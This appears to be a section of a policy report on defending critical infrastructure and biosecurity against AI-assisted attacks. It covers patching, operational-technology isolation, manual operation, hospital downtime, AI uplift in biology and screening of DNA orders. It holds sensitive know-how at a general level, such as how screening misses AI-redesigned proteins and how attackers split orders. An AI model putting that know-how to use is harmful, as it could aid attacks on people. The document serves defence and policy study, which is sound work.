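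Maintainers still have to review this work. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which security engineers check AI findings and help maintainers fix them, because finding flaws protects nobody unless they are fixed. In the first week, the engineers sent 64 proposed code changes and 51 problem reports to 19 open-source projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Dozens of engineers at a security company cleared their schedules to do this, and few projects could arrange that much help for themselves.

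Without such help, automatic patching can shift the backlog from writing patches to reviewing them. Reuters reports that the PHP project was receiving nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year earlier, while the number of contributors had not doubled. A patch that removes a flaw can also break programs that relied on the old behaviour. AI can test for some of this, but the maintainers have to decide how much breakage their users should accept.

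### Fewer flaws and fewer old systems

Developers would have less to repair if they wrote software in languages that prevent common flaws. In older languages such as C, programmers have to manage memory themselves. A program may write past the end of the space reserved for some data, or use memory it has already released, and an attacker can sometimes use either mistake to take control of the machine. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors by rejecting faulty code during compilation or stopping the program before it does damage.

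The benefit could be large. About two-thirds of the public vulnerability records on Anthropic's November dashboard are memory errors of these types. The share in all software may be lower, because the company scanned many programs written in C. Both PHP flaws were also memory errors.

Memory safety does not prevent mistakes in a program's logic. One of the worst flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. The library did not check certificates properly, which would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website's identity. The same mistake is possible in any programming language. Memory-safe programs can also contain small "unsafe" sections where the programmer manages memory directly. Firecracker, a program that separates customers' workloads on shared servers, is written mostly in Rust but still appears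 on the dashboard with a memory error.

Anthropic lists rewriting old programs among the tasks AI could do, but a rewritten program may behave differently in ways that matter to its users, and it can contain new logic errors. The best components to rewrite first are small ones that handle data from strangers, such as the code that opens email attachments.

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Suppose a program copies a patient's name into a space that holds 100 characters. A tester might try names of 10, 99 and 101 characters, while a proof would show that no name of any length can overflow the space. Developers have verified whole programs this way, including seL4, a small operating-system core. But verifying seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of code took years of expert work, and a modern browser has millions of lines.

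A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, so a program without a password check can pass if the specification doesn't require one. A proof that a program encrypts data correctly doesn't help if somebody breaks the encryption method. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Anthropic announced it had broken lattice cryptography, a technique that experts had expected to withstand quantum computers. The company said the result had no practical consequences for today's security systems. Formal verification is therefore most useful for small, critical components that rarely change, such as the code that isolates one program from another.

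New languages and proofs do not help with systems that nobody updates. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026), and about 7.7% were on version 5, whose support ended in 2018. Unsupported versions may never receive a patch through the normal route. Gulf News' *Websites across Europe taken down as PHP flaws spark alarm* (2026) reports that the PHP team made an exception and published limited fixes for three of them, but only as source code, which many small site owners would not know how to use.

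Retiring an old system removes its flaws permanently, including those nobody has found. But owners often keep old systems because something else depends on them. Moving a website from PHP 7 to PHP 8 can mean revising its code, and a hospital's only link to a laboratory may run on an old server. Paid support can protect such systems until they are replaced, and some companies sell fixes for versions as old as PHP 5.5. But it also lets owners postpone the replacement, so a support contract should come with a date for switching the system off. For the controllers in pumps and power stations, that date may be many years away.

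## How can power, water and hospitals keep working after an attack succeeds?

Power, water and hospital services can keep working through a successful attack if staff can disconnect the equipment from outside networks, run it by hand and rebuild its software from clean copies. These preparations matter most for operational technology, because its owners usually cannot patch it in the days or weeks before a fast attacker strikes.

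### Why operational technology is slow to repair

A pump or freezer can run for 20 years, but its maker may stop updating the software much earlier. In ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C*, Daniel dos Santos of the security firm Forescout describes a "difficult gap between the equipment's useful physical life and its supported digital life".

Even when a patch exists, installing it often means stopping the equipment, so a water company may have to wait months for planned maintenance. Some controllers also have a safety function, such as shutting down an overheating boiler. Patching one can mean testing and certifying it again, because a patch that delays the shutdown by a few seconds could be more dangerous than the flaw it removes. Similarly, hospitals often need the manufacturer's approval before modifying scanners and drug pumps.

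Remote access made the problem worse because designers of older controllers assumed that only people inside the plant could reach them, so some controllers obey any command they receive. Operators later connected them to other networks to monitor equipment remotely and forecast when parts would fail. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Agencies Release New Guidance to Secure Industrial Networks* describes these uses as real benefits that came with a larger risk of physical harm.

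AI makes exposed devices easier to find. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) covers a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Of the respondents, 44% named devices reachable from the internet as a way in for attackers, up from 33% in 2025, and 39% had seen automated scanning and exploitation of such devices. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey, says that attackers use largely the same entry points as a year earlier but that their attacks are faster, more numerous and harder to notice. Victims often cannot tell whether AI ran a scan, so the survey is better evidence that devices are exposed than that attackers are using AI.

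### Recent attacks on refrigerators and water systems

In October 2026, hackers tampered with refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets and other retailers, according to IBTimes UK's *Supermarket Freezers Hit 50°C in Europe-Wide Cyber-Attack*. Similar attacks followed on 2 November in at least nine European countries, according to Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe's Supermarkets*. A Swedish store found its freezers at 50°C, and a Belgian butcher lost about €15,000 of meat. At least six refrigeration systems at US military facilities had failed in August, but investigators have not said why.

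The European attackers probably had little need for AI. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI was used. According to the NCSC, the French fridges were connected directly to the internet with default passwords. Danfoss, one of the manufacturers, said most of the affected systems were older products that no longer received updates.

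Three weeks' warning was not enough time to fix all the refrigeration units. Sabcobel operates refrigeration for the Delhaize supermarket chain. Its head, Stephan Moelans, told the Belga news agency that the company had been trying to protect its customers since the October attack, but the units needed physical modifications. Dozens of Delhaize stores had problems in November. Outlook India found no confirmed attack on medical refrigerators in this campaign, though hospitals and drug warehouses also depend on remotely managed cooling.

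The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that hackers hit operational technology at more than 30 community water systems on 26 and 27 July. Braham's plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible. Plymouth lost communications with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations but kept operating manually. Officials have not named the attacker or the flaw that was exploited, so AI use has not been established.

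In an advisory of 19 August, US agencies said hackers in a different campaign were targeting Siemens industrial controllers with AI-generated scripts (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The agencies described this as reconnaissance and capability development, not as an outage caused by AI. On 6 October, *US cyber resilience, oversight tested in series of attacks* (Jones, 2026) reported growing alarm about attacks on key industrial sites. That alarm is not evidence that the attackers used AI, and the August advisory is a stronger source on whether attackers are using it.

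### Keeping attackers away from the controllers

The cheapest defence is to take equipment off the public internet, so that attackers scanning for exposed controllers can't find it. Forescout observed 12,976 exposed refrigeration services in 99 countries, according to ITPro. The drawback is that technicians who used to change settings from home have to drive to the site or sign in through a guarded gateway.

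Owners can only disconnect devices they know about. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security* cites a report by US government auditors, who found that two years after the deadline, only seven of 22 civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to list their connected devices.

An intruder who enters through an office email account can still reach controllers that are off the internet by moving across the company's network. Separating the office network from the controllers makes this much harder. In Sweden, the supermarket group ICA said all 23 of its affected stores had connected their refrigeration outside its centrally managed network, according to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*. This suggests that the managed network helped protect the other stores, although the attackers may never have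 tried them.

The most detailed public advice on separation comes from CI Fortify, an initiative of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* describes its two aims as isolation, which means disconnecting from outside networks and suppliers, and recovery, which means restoring compromised systems while still disconnected. CISA and its partners published a guide to isolation on 28 July 2026 (CISA, 2026).

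The guide, hosted by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), distinguishes separation from isolation. Two networks are physically separate if they share no switches, servers or other active equipment. An operator can isolate its controllers if it can disconnect them and still deliver the service. A water company's pump controllers might be separate but still rely on an office server to check passwords or the time. If staff cut the connection, the pumps could stop. The agencies therefore advise operators to move such functions inside the control network and to test the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one system alone can miss what the others need.

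Isolation need not happen all at once. In the guide's example, an invented electricity company proceeds in five steps:

1. It blocks staff who work from home from reaching the control systems.
2. It blocks remote access from its own offices.
3. It cuts every connection between the office and control networks.
4. It cuts the less important links to other companies' control systems.
5. It isolates its vital systems completely.

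The company decides in advance what would trigger each step. The early steps cost little and block some of the routes attackers usually take. The last step interrupts automatic exchanges with neighbouring utilities, so staff must handle them by telephone or by hand.

The agencies warn that systems isolated for long periods miss patches and that outside specialists can no longer monitor them. Staff also carry more files in on USB drives, and the machines that check those drives for malicious code may miss updates too. In the SANS survey, 24% of respondents named removable media as a way in for attackers, up from 15% a year earlier.

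An intruder may already be inside the network when the operator isolates it. CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict "threat actors will have some access to the OT network" and that outside connections will be unreliable, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Isolation stops the intruder from sending new commands, but it does not remove malicious software already in place. The operator still has to find that software or rebuild the affected machines.

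Operators that need constant data from their controllers, and so cannot cut the link, can use a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. A typical diode has a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other, so no command can travel back, whatever software the attacker controls. A water company could send tank levels to its office this way, but its engineers could no longer adjust the pumps from there, and programs that expect a reply to each message may fail. A diode also does not stop malware from an infected laptop that a contractor plugs in on the protected side.

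### Limits that software cannot override

A physical limit prevents the worst damage even if an attacker completely controls the software. A relief valve opens when the pressure in a pipe gets too high, and no command can close it. Water companies can feed chlorine from a tank that holds only one day's supply, so that a pump running at full speed empties the tank before it can poison a town's water.

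Hoffman recommends building similar limits into the software of plants where AI adjusts the equipment. The control system would reject values that the equipment cannot safely handle, cap how quickly a value can change and require a person to approve changes that affect safety. These checks work well against mistakes and against an attacker who controls only the AI, but less well against one who has taken over the controller. The Hacker News reports that intruders disabled shutdown and alarm logic in a separate campaign that US agencies link to Iran. At least one limit should therefore be enforced outside the controller.

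The refrigeration attacks show why such limits take careful design. Freezers have to warm their cooling coils regularly to melt the ice, so a limit can't simply forbid heating. Moelans said that the attackers had switched the units into this defrost mode. A useful limit would allow defrosting but end it after a fixed time or at a fixed temperature, using a thermostat with no network connection. A separate thermometer with its own alarm would cost less, but it would only help if somebody were awake to respond.

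A physical limit makes a plant less flexible day to day, because an engineer has to visit and change the part if the plant later needs to run outside the old range. The limit also doesn't protect against harmful commands within the normal range. An attacker can still turn off a pump, because operators sometimes need to do so.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project on services that people need to survive, argues that solutions for resilience "will often come from non-cyber-oriented approaches". Physical limits are the best example because they protect against undiscovered flaws and don't need security updates.

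### Manual operation and the Ukrainian blackout

On 23 December 2015 hackers took control of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, and power returned within about six hours. The companies' control systems took months to recover fully. AI played no part in the attack, which happened years before AI models could carry one out.

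The Ukrainian companies restored power long before they restored their computers, because they still had breakers that could be operated by hand and crews who knew how to do it. A more automated grid with fewer crews might have been without power for longer. In Minnesota, Plymouth used manual operation and Braham had an outage. This is consistent with the same lesson, but the comparison is weak because the attackers may have done different things in the two cities.

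Running these systems by hand requires physical switches, enough people for every shift and regular practice. It is also less efficient, since an operator who visits a pumping station twice a day will keep the water flowing but waste more energy than a controller that adjusts the pumps every minute. Some tasks are also too hard to do by hand. Crews can close breakers one at a time, but nobody could balance a national grid by telephone for long, because supply and demand have to match from second to second.

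### Backups, spare parts and restarting a grid

Manual operation gives staff time to rebuild the control systems. To rebuild them, an operator needs offline copies of its business records and of each controller's program and settings. Without these, an engineer may have to work out from old drawings how the plant is supposed to run. Staff have to make a new copy after every change and test that it loads. They should also keep some older copies, because a backup made after an attacker alters a program would restore the altered version. Intruders altered the files that hold controllers' programs in the campaign linked to Iran.

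Spare parts help when an attack damages equipment. In Ukraine, hackers corrupted the devices that connected substations to control centres, and the power companies had to replace them. A spare controller costs little compared with a day without water, though it ages on the shelf and needs the same updates as the one in use. Large transformers are harder to stock because manufacturers build many of them to order, delivery can take more than a year, and a small utility can't afford to leave one idle. Utilities can share a stock of spares if their equipment is compatible. The CI Fortify guide warns that in a crisis operators will compete for the same suppliers, fuel, chemicals and incident responders, so a contract for emergency help may be worth little if 30 neighbours have contracts with the same firm.

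Restarting a grid after a total blackout is harder still, because most power stations need electricity to start. Grid operators therefore pay a few stations to be able to start without outside power, which is called a black start. A hydroelectric plant with its own small generator can do this. It sends power down a line to a larger station, which uses it to start its pumps and fans. The operators then reconnect customers in small blocks. If they connect too many at once, demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and disconnect to protect themselves, and the operators have to start again. Once several restarted areas are stable, the operators match their frequencies and join them together.

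After the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, operators restored the transmission grids by early the next morning, with help from hydroelectric plants and connections to neighbouring countries. After an attack, operators would also have to check that nobody could open the breakers again, and they might not trust the readings on their screens. They would need telephones that work without mains power and staff who had rehearsed restarting the grid. A country pays for these drills and for black-start stations, which can start without power from the grid, even though it may never need them.

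### One water company under attack

Suppose a water company supplies a town from a tank that holds enough water for 12 hours of normal use. At 2 a.m., attackers stop the pumps that fill it. The table shows what happens next, first with none of these defences and then with all of them. The times are invented.

| Time | Without the defences | With the defences |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Attackers reach the pump controller over the internet, stop the pumps and make the screen show normal readings | Attackers cannot reach the controller over the internet, so they use a contractor's infected laptop to stop the pumps |
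| 02:30 | Nobody notices | A pressure gauge with its own alarm wakes the duty operator |
| 04:00 | The tank has lost two hours of water | The operator has disconnected the control network and started the pumps with switches on the wall |
| 08:00 | Staff arrive to find the tank half empty and call the contractor, who is busy with other victims | Staff test the water by hand and visit each pumping station in turn |
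| 14:00 | The tank runs dry | The town has water, and engineers load a clean program onto a spare controller |
| Fifth day | The contractor finishes rebuilding the controller's program | The pumps have run automatically since the second day |

The town keeps its water if

**hours of stored water > hours to notice + hours to restart the pumps**

The prepared company takes half an hour to notice and an hour and a half to restart, well within its 12 hours of stored water. The unprepared company takes six hours to notice and then cannot restart the pumps for days. If it asks residents to halve their use from eight in the morning and they do, the remaining six hours of water will last 12, until eight in the evening. National Law Review's *Cyber-Attack Downs More Than 30 Water Utilities Simultaneously* (2026) reports that some Minnesota communities made that request because stored water was limited.

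Attackers got into the prepared company. None of its defences was perfect, and the laptop bypassed two of them. The alarm, the switches and the backup still protected the town because they did not depend on keeping attackers out.

Many small utilities are closer to the first column. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters of the security company iCounter says a typical one has "one IT person covering everything from email to the PLCs" (the programmable controllers that run the plant). Such a utility cannot run its own security team, but it could still fit a separate alarm, label the manual switches and keep a paper copy of its isolation plan. *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, from the water sector's information-sharing body, WaterISAC, recommends the paper copy and a list of every connection into the control network.

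### Thirty days of hospital care without connected systems

Hospitals also have to know how long they can keep working without their computers. In 2023 the American Hospital Association spoke of planning for outages of "up to four weeks", but it now treats about a month as the minimum. Its *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness* (2025) recommends plans that ensure clinical and business continuity "for at least 30 days". A readiness programme it launched in May 2026 with the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, covers outages of "30 days or longer".

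Experience supports a target of about that length. The University of Vermont Medical Center lost its electronic records for 28 days after a cyberattack, according to the American Hospital Association. A plan for a two-day outage would not have been enough. The center's regional laboratory could not send results to other hospitals, so patients elsewhere also had to wait.

When a hospital's electronic systems fail, staff can keep records on paper, but they may lose automatic warnings that a patient is allergic to a drug or that two drugs interact dangerously. In 2025, the American Hospital Association warned hospitals that losing such built-in protocols can put patients at risk, and that staff may not be proficient in manual procedures. It recommended that every shift have a downtime coach, who helps colleagues with the paper procedures, and a downtime safety officer. Younger staff may never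 have written a prescription by hand, so a hospital that has worked electronically for longer may need more practice.

The Association also wants hospitals to list the outside services they cannot do without, including cloud providers, and to prepare an on-site substitute for each. A hospital can print its medication lists every night in case the records go down, but it cannot easily replace an outside laboratory. For 30 days it would have to postpone some treatments and send some patients elsewhere, and it should decide in advance which ones. It would also need power and water for those 30 days, but many hospitals hold only a few days' fuel for their generators.

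### Should infrastructure operators rely on AI?

AI could help operators of essential services notice attacks sooner, so that they use up less of their reserves before responding. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published by the OT Cyber Coalition on 17 November 2026, makes 18 recommendations to the US government on basic security, AI-enabled defences for operational technology and resilience during disruption. The recommendations are based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and cybersecurity. Roundtables are a good way to learn what operators struggle with, but they are weak evidence that a particular defence works. The coalition is also an industry body founded by companies that sell security for operational technology, and these companies would profit from some of the recommended spending.

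In *Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky are more worried about AI inside the infrastructure. They compare adopting it to utilities connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s, which exposed them to cyber threats they still struggle with. AI needs data centres, which need power, water and telecommunications. If the power company in turn needs AI to run the grid, a failure of either can disable the other. *Load-Bearing* also predicts that AI will gradually replace human labour, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in.

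Losing staff would make it harder to run systems manually. Suppose a water company has 12 pumping stations, and switching each one to manual takes an operator 45 minutes, including the drive. Six operators can switch them all in an hour and a half. If automation has reduced the team to two, the same work takes four and a half hours, assuming they still remember how to do it. The company would not notice this delay in normal operation, when the only visible effect of having fewer operators is a lower wage bill.

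Much depends on whether the AI can send commands or only read data. Among the operational AI systems in the SANS survey, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Another 26% of respondents did not know whether theirs could. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that, in a different survey by Takepoint Research, only 11.9% of respondents had formally reviewed which AI-driven decisions could affect physical processes or safety. The security vendors Nozomi Networks and BlastWave sponsored that survey, but this finding does little to help them sell AI.

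In the Takepoint survey, operators used AI for security mostly to detect threats and monitor networks, which is safer than letting it adjust the plant directly. An AI model that receives readings through a data diode can warn staff about a strange pattern, but an attacker who takes over the model cannot use it to move a valve. The attacker could still hide an alarm or raise false ones, so the company would want to keep its simple pressure gauge. The company also gives up some speed and efficiency by not letting AI make the adjustments.

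Where AI does control equipment, the operator can stay able to work without it by switching it off on scheduled days and having the staff on duty run the plant. If they cannot keep the service going, the operator has cut too many jobs or too much training. Pendleton and colleagues argue that operators should make such choices now, because reversing them will become far more expensive once AI is built into the systems.

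## How far does AI raise the risk of a biological attack, and where can one be stopped?

AI probably raises the risk of a biological attack, but so far it helps much more with planning and design than with laboratory work. The best place to stop an attacker is at the purchase of synthetic DNA, because checking orders works whichever AI model the attacker used. However, these checks are still voluntary for many DNA sellers in the United States and the United Kingdom.

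### Four obstacles to an attack

Someone who wants to cause an outbreak needs knowledge, materials, equipment and practical skill. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI increases a person's ability to complete a task. The table shows where uplift could matter.

| Obstacle | What it involves | How AI could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understanding the biology and planning the work | It explains published research and finds mistakes in a plan |
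| Materials | Obtaining biological material that suppliers and governments control | Little directly, though suppliers may not recognise AI-designed sequences |
| Equipment | Having the use of a suitable laboratory | Little directly, though AI can operate automated laboratories that rent out their services |
| Practical skill | Carrying out delicate work that written methods only partly describe | It suggests why an experiment failed, and it can direct robots |

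How much AI raises the risk of a biological attack depends on who uses it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect lone attackers to gain mostly information, while organised groups can pool the skills and equipment to use it. States gain proportionally less because they already have experts, but a small improvement to a state programme could matter more than a large improvement to a beginner's efforts.

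### A trial with 153 novices

The largest test of practical skill is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

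Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The gap in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

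Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices would succeed at a task without AI, the central estimate implies that 28 would succeed with it. The interval runs from about 15 to about 52, so AI could slightly hinder novices, make no difference or more than double their success rate.

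Small gains at each step could multiply. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. The trial did not show this effect. The same analysis estimated an uplift of 1.32 for the three central tasks together, but that estimate is just as uncertain.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the central tasks, and outside forecasters had also expected AI to more than double the success rate. The trial is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect, because a trial of this size with so few successes had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds.

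The work in the study was also easier than a real attacker's in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI and could not study at home, while a determined attacker would have more time.

The models have since improved, and no laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, observes that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles. The earlier trial ended in August 2025 and was published the following February, by which time companies had replaced most of the models it used.

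A larger uplift in a repeat trial would be worrying, but the risk of an outbreak might not rise in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a fivefold uplift in such a trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecast is a judgement, but it makes sense if skill is only one of several obstacles.

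### Is practical skill still the main obstacle?

AI already outperforms many experts on written and digital tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a test of laboratory troubleshooting in which the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own specialities. They also cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of digital tasks as novices with only the internet. Earlier studies by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND found that AI gave no significant help in planning an attack, but they used much older models.

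Experts disagreed about how much this matters well before the newest models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) described two camps. One thinks building, storing and spreading a biological weapon is far harder than most people realise, and cites the lack of major attacks in recent decades. The other cites scientists who have made powerful viruses from commercially available ingredients. Neither argument is conclusive, because the absence of attacks may reflect a lack of capable people who wanted to carry one out, and the scientists who made viruses were already experts.

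A more recent analysis, reviewed by Chan and colleagues, argues that the need for hands-on experience is overstated because current frontier models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus from purchased DNA. Accurate guidance does not guarantee that a novice would succeed, however. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) similarly claims that AI models can give "meaningful technical guidance" throughout the process of engineering a pathogen.

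The trial partly supports both camps. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive, a task that experts had thought would need a mentor. The later tasks were much harder than expected. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people learn some techniques better by watching them. But AI also made errors unrelated to participants' manual skill. Models often recommended the wrong sequences and chemicals for assembling DNA, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

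Automation could also make manual skill less important. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. Cloud laboratories, which run experiments that customers design remotely, could let an attacker avoid the manual work altogether. If the laboratory's staff check experiments before running them, the attacker would still have to get past that check.

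A lack of practical skill probably still stops most novices. It is a much weaker barrier for people with some training, who can ask AI better questions and notice wrong answers. No laboratory trial of any size seems to have tested such people, although they are likely to become dangerous before novices do. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts find uplift hard to measure rigorously because biological data are uncertain and much laboratory knowledge is unwritten.

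Designing a new pathogen is a different problem from making a known one. Specialised biological AI models can design working proteins, and researchers have used two of these models to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the genomes produced viable viruses. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has yet taken a new human pathogen from AI design to successful testing. Such a pathogen would need several traits at once, such as the ability to spread and to evade immunity, which a new sequence alone does not provide.

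### How developers classify their own models

Developers' risk classifications sound more alarming than the trial's results. OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "High" if it could give meaningful help to someone with basic training who wants to create a known biological threat. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology in the model's system card (a safety report published with a model). Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

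These classifications are partly precautionary, so they are consistent with a modest result in the laboratory. When OpenAI first applied the High label in 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but it put the safeguards in place because it could not rule this out. In addition, Anthropic's statement is about well-resourced attackers, whom Hong and colleagues did not study.

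The companies rate the risk of their own models, and outsiders cannot easily check the ratings. A company could benefit from a low rating, which avoids costly safeguards, or from a high one, which advertises a powerful model. Steph Guerra, who led a separate RAND report on AI-enabled weapons, reached a conclusion similar to Anthropic's on novel weapons. She told Axios that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

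### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Whatever help an attacker gets from AI, a design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody turns it into physical material. Laboratories usually buy the DNA they need from specialised companies. Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before delivery. Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes the process from inside a company that sells DNA:

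1. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
2. If it finds a worrying match, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use.
3. The company decides whether to make the DNA.

The customer check matters because most orders that look worrying are legitimate. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year and one of them is malicious. If the software wrongly flags 1% of harmless orders, staff will have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms to find at most one malicious order. They can only tell them apart by asking who the customer is, such as a vaccine laboratory, and why they need the sequence.

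A customer may split a dangerous sequence into orders that each look harmless. A company can defend against this by checking each new order together with the customer's past ones. If the orders go to different companies, this helps only if the companies share information, which raises problems of privacy and commercial secrecy.

Benchtop synthesisers are compact machines that let customers make DNA in their own laboratories without ordering it from a seller. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), notes that US export rules do not cover most of these machines. It recommends that manufacturers check who buys them and build in software that blocks dangerous sequences.

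### When AI redesigns a dangerous protein

Screening that looks for similarity can miss a sequence that AI has rewritten. Wittmann and colleagues, a Microsoft-led team, tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025). They used freely available AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran them through four screening programs. The programs recognised the natural proteins well but missed many of the redesigned ones.

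The team told the software makers privately and worked with them on repairs before publishing, much as security researchers do with software flaws. The repaired programs detected on average about 97% of the variants most likely to keep their harmful function.

The 97% figure covers only those most promising variants, which the researchers chose by computer prediction. They did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. A customer who can try repeatedly would also get about three in 100 such designs through. But the other 97 would trigger alarms, and a company that investigates its alarms would have good reason to look closely at that customer.

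Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the law to require function-based screening, which predicts what a sequence does whether or not it resembles a known threat. This would close the gap in principle, but function is difficult to predict, and a program that flags anything possibly harmful would add to the false alarms. The law could instead set a detection rate that any screening method must reach in regular tests. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends a similar approach for US rules, building on NIST's benchmarks.

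### Who has to screen?

Better software helps only if companies use it. Many sellers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members voluntarily follow a common screening protocol. Gammack calls this "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can win customers from those that screen. His own company already screens, so it would benefit from a law that imposed the same costs on its competitors, but his argument is still sound because an attacker needs only one seller that does not check.

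In the United States, the binding rules mostly depend on federal money. Newsroom America listed a new policy on nucleic acid screening on 23 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls the government's system for federally funded science workable and says Congress could extend it to everyone else. The system does not currently cover private buyers who use no federal money.

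A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would close this gap. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen both orders and customers. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar requirements within the state, though Gammack warns that buyers could easily get round a patchwork of state laws.

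Possessing certain listed pathogens and toxins without authorisation is a US crime, but Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that the list does not cover a newly designed pathogen. A separate law bans developing any biological agent as a weapon, but prosecutors have to prove that purpose, and it does not require DNA sellers to check anything.

The UK government published voluntary screening guidance for companies in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require sellers to carry out checks, but it will not be binding unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

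National laws leave foreign sellers free to supply customers elsewhere. Hopkins suggests that the United States could influence these sellers, without waiting for an international treaty, by making screening a condition of selling there. This would do little about a small supplier that has no American customers and doesn't want any.

### Other places to stop an attack

DNA screening cannot stop an attacker who gets material another way, for example by stealing it from a laboratory. In January 2026 RAND and Helena, an organisation that works on global problems, held a two-day workshop in Washington to look for defences at every stage leading to an attack. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 participants worked in small teams on AI models, supply chains and gaps in governance. For each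 proposed mitigation, the teams identified what it would depend on, how it might fail and who would be responsible.

A workshop with 22 people cannot show that a measure works, but it is useful to ask how each one fails. The table does this for the defences against misuse that Chan, Sherwood-Randall and their colleagues discuss.

| Stage | Measure | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | AI companies block dangerous requests and watch for misuse | The attacker uses an open-weight model without safeguards |
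| Design | Developers limit the riskiest biological AI tools and data to verified researchers | A similar tool is already public |
| Buying DNA | Sellers check sequences and customers | A seller does not take part, or its software misses the sequence |
| Making DNA in a laboratory | Machines refuse dangerous sequences | Older machines lack the safeguard |
| Experiments | Cloud and contract laboratories check clients and their requests | No uniform rule requires these checks |

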